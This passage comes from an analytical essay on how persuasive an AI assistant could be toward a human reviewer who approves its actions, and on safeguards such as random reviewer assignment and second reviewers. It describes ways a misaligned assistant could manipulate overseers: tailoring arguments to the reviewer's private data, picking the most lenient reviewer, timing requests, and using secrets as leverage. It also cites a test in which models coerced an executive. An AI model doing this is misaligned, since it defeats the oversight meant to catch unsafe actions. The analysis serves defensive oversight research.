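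The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal data, because the groups differed in how the chatbot tried to persuade them, not in what it knew about them. It does suggest that months of contact with a persuasive AI don't necessarily have a large effect. A likely reason is that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so it would have had few chances to argue. An assistant that works on a database has far more chances to bring it up.

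The open conversation worked well on people who had already used a chatbot for eight weeks, so familiarity does not seem to make people immune to AI persuasion. Without a group of newcomers for comparison, we can't tell whether familiarity made them more or less persuadable.

### Why large effects have not shown up

If AI can out-argue champion debaters, we might expect to see its influence in elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of this in politics and on social media and found almost none. The essay relies on several kinds of evidence:

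- Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections and acknowledged that the ads were not very effective. Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost heavily.
- Polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. If AI ads had produced a late swing, Tadepalli argues, the Republicans should have beaten their polls.
- One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied. Of those, 10% to 20% kept talking for an hour or more.
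- OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models covered five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

The election results are weak evidence about AI persuasion in either direction. A party can lose for many reasons, and nobody knows how it would have done without the ads. AI-generated ads are also mostly cheaper versions of one-way messages, which had small effects long before AI, while the experiments that found large effects tested conversations.

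The texting campaign's figures are more informative because they show where the persuasion fails. Suppose a conversation moves the people who reply by 13 points, about as much as in the recent laboratory experiments. If 1.7% of the targeted voters reply, the average effect on everyone targeted is 0.017 × 13, or about 0.2 points. A four-point polling error would hide an effect that small, even if the chatbot were as persuasive as the experiments suggest.

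Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. One estimate cited in the article puts the cost of persuading a voter with an AI chatbot at $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. AI has made arguments very cheap to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people. As another example, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

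Linch gives the real-world record more weight than the experiments and guesses that current AI is between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and attracting attention. But Linch is only moderately confident, and notes that ethical and practical limits may prevent experiments from showing everything that models can do.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a much more capable AI could reach people through their allies and social media, so they might be unable to avoid it. This is a prediction about future systems, and the failure of today's influence campaigns is weak evidence for or against it.

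None of the evidence from elections or influence operations isolates the effect of personal data. Campaigns have used voter data for decades, so many of these messages were probably targeted to some degree. The weak results suggest that data does not easily overcome people's lack of interest, but no campaign has published results comparing the same AI messages with and without personal data.

### Why an overseer is a different case

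The reviewer has to deal with the assistant's requests as part of her job, so she answers nearly every one, while only one or two voters in a hundred reply to a campaign chatbot. The assistant can also raise its subject right away, without waiting for it to come up as Kalla's chatbot had to. And its effect on the reviewer only has to last until she clicks, but a campaign that persuades a voter in September needs the effect to last until November.

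The main explanations for the missing effects in politics do not apply to the overseer. But the laboratory effects may not apply to her either, because her job is to look for problems, and she may only skim the request even though she has to answer it.

The reviewer's situation also changes how useful personal data is. In the phishing experiments, personal facts helped strangers get busy people to take an email seriously. On ChangeMyView, where people had explained their views and asked for counterarguments, five personal attributes made no detectable difference. This would make sense if personal data mainly helps to win attention and trust, which the reviewer's assistant largely has already. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the ChangeMyView result is too imprecise to support much. A good reason drawn from the reviewer's own messages could still help persuade her.

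### Cases close to oversight

A few incidents involve people who test, maintain or make decisions about AI systems. In a 2025 test by Anthropic, models used a fictional executive's secret as leverage, which is coercion rather than persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model had tried to win over a software maintainer.

Blake Lemoine was a real overseer who changed his mind. As a Google engineer, he tested LaMDA, a conversational language model, for discriminatory language, and after months of conversations he became convinced that it was sentient. He published an edited transcript in June 2022 to support this claim, and also invited a lawyer to represent the model. Google placed him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, rejected his claims and dismissed him in July.

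LaMDA could use what Lemoine typed, but there is no public evidence that it had access to his emails, files or any other record of his life. In the transcript, he tells the model that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. The reply is yes. A tendency to agree with the user's assumptions would be enough to produce this answer, without any plan to persuade him.

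Lemoine's background may have mattered more than any data the model had about him. He was also a priest, and he told the *Washington Post* that he had reached his conclusion about LaMDA as a priest, not as a scientist. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. An average over all these people would have shown almost no effect. The case illustrates how much can depend on who oversees a model, even when the model does nothing to choose that person.

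The campaign to keep GPT-4o involved many more people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Some described the model as a friend or partner. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

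These users tried to influence a decision about which AI system would stay in use, and the first time they succeeded, though they weren't overseers in the usual sense. Their attachment doesn't prove that GPT-4o persuaded them, because it may have been better at something they valued. There is also no sign that it organized the campaign.

Personal history probably contributed to the attachment, since many of these users had told the model about their problems for months and ChatGPT could remember some of what they said. But ChatGPT's memory is tied to the user's account, so the stored facts were still available to the newer models. If only those facts had mattered, users would have lost little by switching models. Many said they missed GPT-4o's warmth and way of talking. The five-day study of chatbot memory also found that people came to feel closer to a chatbot that remembered nothing from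 one day to the next.

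## What the evidence implies for overseers whose data an AI can read

Few people in these experiments and incidents were in the reviewer's position, so an estimate for her has to start from results for the public and adjust for how she differs. The most precise estimate of how much personalization adds to persuasion, 0.43 percentage points, comes from UK adults who discussed politics with a model that knew a little about them. Some differences between those adults and an overseer change how much personal data adds to the assistant's persuasiveness. Others change how persuasive the assistant is whether or not it has the data, so they are no reason to restrict its access.

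### Richer data and longer contact

Eight months of messages would show how the reviewer decided on similar requests, whom she wants to please and which approvals she regrets. This should increase the persuasive advantage the AI gets from personal data, because such data has helped most when the AI could use it to offer a reason. In the stock-ranking experiment, facts about people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking by 24 percentage points. But the phishing experiment and the predictions from old Reddit posts showed that more data does not always help. Data probably helps when it contains something relevant to the decision, as a record of the reviewer's past approvals almost certainly does.

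Persuasion could accumulate over months of contact. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained. If the assistant has one persuasive conversation with the reviewer each month, each conversation adds 8 points to her support for its plans, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total approaches 8/(1 − 0.4), or about 13 points. This guess is on the high side, since the assistant would eventually run out of new arguments.

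That calculation doesn't depend on personal data, so it describes a larger generic effect. Contact could also raise the premium, because the assistant can see which of its requests the reviewer approved and write the next one accordingly. And people may get used to an AI that knows a lot about them, as the five-day study of chatbot memory suggested.

Earned trust may likewise make everything the assistant writes more persuasive. It would increase how much personal data adds to that persuasiveness only if it made the reviewer more receptive to personal appeals in particular, for instance because she no longer wondered why the assistant had brought up her old messages.

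### Questions that are hard to check

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its answers are harder to check. The reviewer can run the script on a copy of the database to see whether it deletes anything, but she has no such test for whether the release is urgent enough to justify a risk. Any argument can therefore influence her more on whether to take the risk. So can the use of her personal data, because the answer depends partly on what she cares about.

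*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do when an adviser they have been relying on starts giving harmful advice. The researchers asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks, and then the researchers secretly replaced it with a model trained to give harmful advice on the last two. Eight people followed all of the harmful advice and four followed some of it.

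People's existing beliefs affected which advice they trusted. Most distrusted the advice to disable the screen lock, which they knew was unwise. They were more likely to trust the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the false justification, that one program might catch what another missed, matched what they already believed. The chatbot had no information about those beliefs, so the match was accidental. An assistant that had read the reviewer's messages could look for a justification that matched her beliefs.

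The experiment probably overstates how easily people follow bad advice, because participants had no internet access and the instructions told them to base their settings on the chatbot's advice. The experiment also can't show that the three good answers caused the chatbot's influence, because nobody received bad advice from the start. Lit and colleagues deliberately excluded security professionals.

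### Expertise

Experiments on doctors give a better idea of how far expertise protects people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

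| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points among the most experienced readers and by 60 among the least experienced. Experience reduced the loss by about two fifths, but the most experienced readers still misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

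Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI did not prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

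Both studies compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap comes from doctors missing the benefit of right advice. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

The trials with radiologists and AI-trained physicians used no information about the doctors, and the AI did not argue with them. They show that experts make many mistakes even without personalization, but they don't measure how much personal data adds to an AI's persuasiveness. The reviewer's position is also somewhat safer, because she knows the assistant is trying to get something from her, whereas the doctors had no reason to suspect their AI adviser of pushing a particular diagnosis.

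Expertise can also make overseers too skeptical. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good AI advice, while novices followed bad advice too readily. Experienced radiologists who dismissed the AI's advice were more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. A reviewer who distrusts everything the assistant writes will approve fewer unsafe scripts but also block safe ones.

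### Suspicion

Suspicion protects an overseer only if she acts on it. Participants in the laptop experiment distrusted the bad chatbot in 17 of the 28 cases where Lit and colleagues could classify their trust, yet most of them followed at least some of its advice. One had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but used them anyway, having no experience of firewalls. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar pattern among physicians, who rated a model's biased answers less favourably but whose own diagnoses often failed to improve or got worse after they saw those answers. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The reviewer at least has an obvious alternative, which is to refuse.

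An overseer could also question the assistant, but this may backfire. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. When they challenged its answer, the model defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept to its original conclusion. The logs don't prove that this changed the consultants' decisions, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, people who challenge a persuader reveal what they doubt. The researchers recommend checking an AI's claims outside the chat.

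A firm opinion offers limited protection too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of the people who opposed the AI's position before the conversation supported it afterwards. Among those who talked to human persuaders, the figure was 24% to 34%, depending on the group of persuaders. Unlike the reviewer, none of these people had a duty to keep opposing the position.

### Records and colleagues

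A company can keep a record of every request the assistant sends, the decision, and the outcome. These records make feedback possible, and feedback was one of the few things that clearly protected people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. An auditor could also compare requests to detect tailoring, such as stressing backups to a cautious reviewer and deadlines to an impatient one. But records can't restore deleted customer data, so they help more against a pattern of bad approvals than against a single disastrous one.

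Requiring two reviewers to agree weakens the effect of personal data in particular. An appeal to one reviewer's fear of being scolded won't sway a colleague who doesn't share it, whereas a good generic argument may convince both. The assistant must therefore either tailor its case to each reviewer or rely on arguments that suit both.

Expertise and records should weaken most kinds of persuasion, but richer personal data should strengthen personalized persuasion in particular. The reviewer may well be harder to persuade than the public overall, yet personal data may account for a larger share of any influence the assistant has over her.

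### How many wrong approvals the data might add

Levy, Yang and Pelrine surveyed eight researchers for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. On average, the researchers estimated that a misaligned AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a bad oversight decision by roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. The paper lists personalization as a possible factor but does not measure it.

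The following example illustrates how much depends on the premium, but it is not a forecast. Suppose reviewers would approve 200 of 1,000 unsafe requests without hearing any argument, and a generic argument raises the approval rate by 14 percentage points, roughly the largest effect on opinions in the experiments with debaters. They would then approve 340. The table shows how three possible premiums would add to that number.

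| Premium | Wrong approvals per 1,000 unsafe requests | Share due to personal data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 pp | 344 | 1% |
| 3 pp | 370 | 8% |
| 14 pp | 480 | 29% |

The lowest premium has the best evidence, but that evidence comes from people unlike the reviewer and from a different kind of data. A premium of 3 percentage points is close to the gap between personalized and generic AI phishing emails among comparable university staff. The highest premium would mean that personal data doubled the argument's effect. The stock-ranking experiment suggests this is possible when someone's circumstances are relevant to the decision and the options are nearly equal. For a routine request to run a script, a premium between 0.4 and 3 percentage points seems the most reasonable guess, though no experiment has tested it.

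Even at the highest estimate of what personal data adds, most of the wrong approvals would happen without it. If expertise reduced the effect of a generic argument by two fifths, as experience reduced the radiologists' losses, the argument would add about 8 points instead of 14, and the reviewers would still approve more than a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The assistant may gain more by choosing which reviewer to ask than by tailoring its argument. Suppose the argument's effect varies between reviewers with a standard deviation (s) of 3 pp, and the assistant's predictions of that effect have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 with the truth. By the earlier formula, the assistant would gain about 1.7 pp by picking the reviewer it predicts is most persuadable out of 20. That is four times the gain from tailoring measured in political conversations.

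Reviewers may differ even more in how readily they approve requests in general. Suppose their approval rates for unsafe scripts had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their past decisions predicted these rates with a correlation of 0.6. Choosing whichever of the 20 reviewers had the most lenient record would then raise the chance of approval by about 11 points. The assistant could do this with only a log of earlier decisions, so blocking its access to private messages would not stop it.

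### Comparing safeguards

The same example allows a rough comparison of safeguards, assuming that one point of opinion equals one reviewer in 100. That conversion may be too high or too low.

| Safeguard | Wrong approvals prevented per 1,000 unsafe requests | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding personal data | 4 | Premium measured on the public |
| Limiting message length and speed | 42 | Throughput test on the public |
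| Assigning reviewers at random, team of 20 | 17 | Illustration with ρ = 0.3 and s = 3 pp |
| Second reviewer who hears the same argument | 224 | Illustration with independent decisions |
| Second reviewer who hears no argument | 272 | Illustration with independent decisions |

Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies would prevent about ten times as many wrong approvals as withholding personal data, but it would do little for a permission prompt that is already one line long. It would also slow reviewers down. In the experiments with debaters, the constrained AI averaged 92 seconds per reply, so a reviewer who received 50 replies a day would spend well over an hour waiting. Its replies averaged 51 words, which may be too few to explain a real danger. A company could limit the AI's arguments but leave the code and test results complete. Since short messages may also make personal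 data more useful to the AI, it makes sense to combine a length limit with restrictions on data.

Assigning reviewers at random keeps the assistant from benefiting by choosing one, but only if it can't withdraw a request and resubmit it until it gets someone lenient. The assistant should not control when requests are sent either, or it could still wait until everyone is in a hurry. The main drawback is that a request may go to someone who doesn't know the database. Drawing at random from the qualified reviewers avoids this, though a small pool makes it easier for the assistant to learn about each of them.

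Second reviewers look far better than the other safeguards, partly because they also catch mistakes unrelated to persuasion. If each reviewer approves 34% of unsafe requests after a generic argument, and their decisions are independent, both approve about 12% (0.34 × 0.34). If the second reviewer sees the script without the assistant's argument and approves 20%, both approve about 7%.

In practice, the two people's decisions would not be independent. The same well-hidden flaw may fool both, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. A second review also takes another person's time, so a company might require it only for irreversible actions. Some companies already require more than one person's approval to protect their most sensitive assets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists this among its protections for unreleased model weights, the files that make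 up a trained model.

The second reviewer could also be another AI system. The researchers who studied the consultants recommend "judge agents", which look for problems in a model's output and raise counterarguments. Judge agents cost less than human reviewers, but they have biases of their own.

The benefit of limiting memory is harder to estimate. People in the five-day study grew closer even to a chatbot that remembered nothing, so deleting an assistant's memory would probably not undo the reviewer's habit of relying on the assistant. It would stop the assistant from learning, request by request, what persuades her, but she would have to repeat her instructions and explain the project again. A company could let the assistant remember facts about the software and forget facts about people, although the two often appear in the same message.

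### Why withholding data may still be worthwhile

The figure of four fewer wrong approvals covers only the kind of persuasion that researchers have measured, not coercion. In Anthropic's 2025 test, for example, models used a fictional executive's secret as leverage. Someone may resist every argument for approving a script and still give in to a threat to expose an affair. An assistant that can't read private messages has much less to threaten people with. Limiting the length of its messages doesn't give the same protection, because a threat can be very short.

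Withholding personal data should reduce flattery too. An assistant without the reviewer's profile is less likely to tell her that a rushed decision was wise. But choosing a model that readily contradicts people may reduce flattery more.

The average increase in persuasion from personal data can also hide rare but severe cases, such as the one reviewer in fifty who has a fear the AI could exploit. Blocking the AI's access to personal data protects that reviewer much more than it protects the average reviewer.

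These benefits come mostly from withholding private chats, personnel files and calendars. A blanket ban would add little safety and make the assistant less useful, because it needs the code and the reviewer's technical comments. Withholding only the personal data would still not protect the reviewer fully, because she may reveal her worries in conversation, and models can infer a lot about people from their public posts.

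### Company and legal rules

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The first ban is more likely to cover an assistant that exploited someone's fear of being scolded by their manager, because that fear does not obviously fit the second ban's list. Even then, the first ban would apply only if the harm was significant.

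The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, comes closer to covering the reviewer's case. It lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers of the most capable models should assess. The definition covers manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations, including through personalized targeting. It is debatable whether a reviewer at a software company is a high-stakes decision-maker, but someone who approves the release of a powerful model probably is.

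Data protection law deals with the assistant's access more directly. The United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what is necessary for their purpose, so an employer would need a good reason to give a coding assistant eight months of someone's private messages.

OpenAI has changed its approach to persuasion more than once. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, included a critical threshold for content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not meet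 its criteria for severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing and argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a societal response does not excuse the company from acting.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal obligations, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Its examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. A separate category, loss of control, includes a model that evades the controls of its developer or user. A model that talks a reviewer into an unsafe approval could fall under this category, but OpenAI's examples concern deception, hidden software flaws and gaps in monitoring, and don't include persuading overseers.

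Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026, still the latest listed in July) makes a similar distinction. It classes harmful manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who use a model for bad ends, and sets an exploratory threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts. A separate threshold covers models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Neither definition mentions personal data about the people being influenced.

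Google DeepMind (2026) also tests manipulation on people, randomly assigning them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI. These comparisons can show how manipulative a model is, but they do not isolate the effect of personal data.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is a different kind of rule because the company uses it to train them. It relies mainly on Claude's judgment, with "hard constraints" for some especially high-stakes behaviours. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight. Manipulating a reviewer into approving an unsafe script would violate that principle, whatever the model knew about her. Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.
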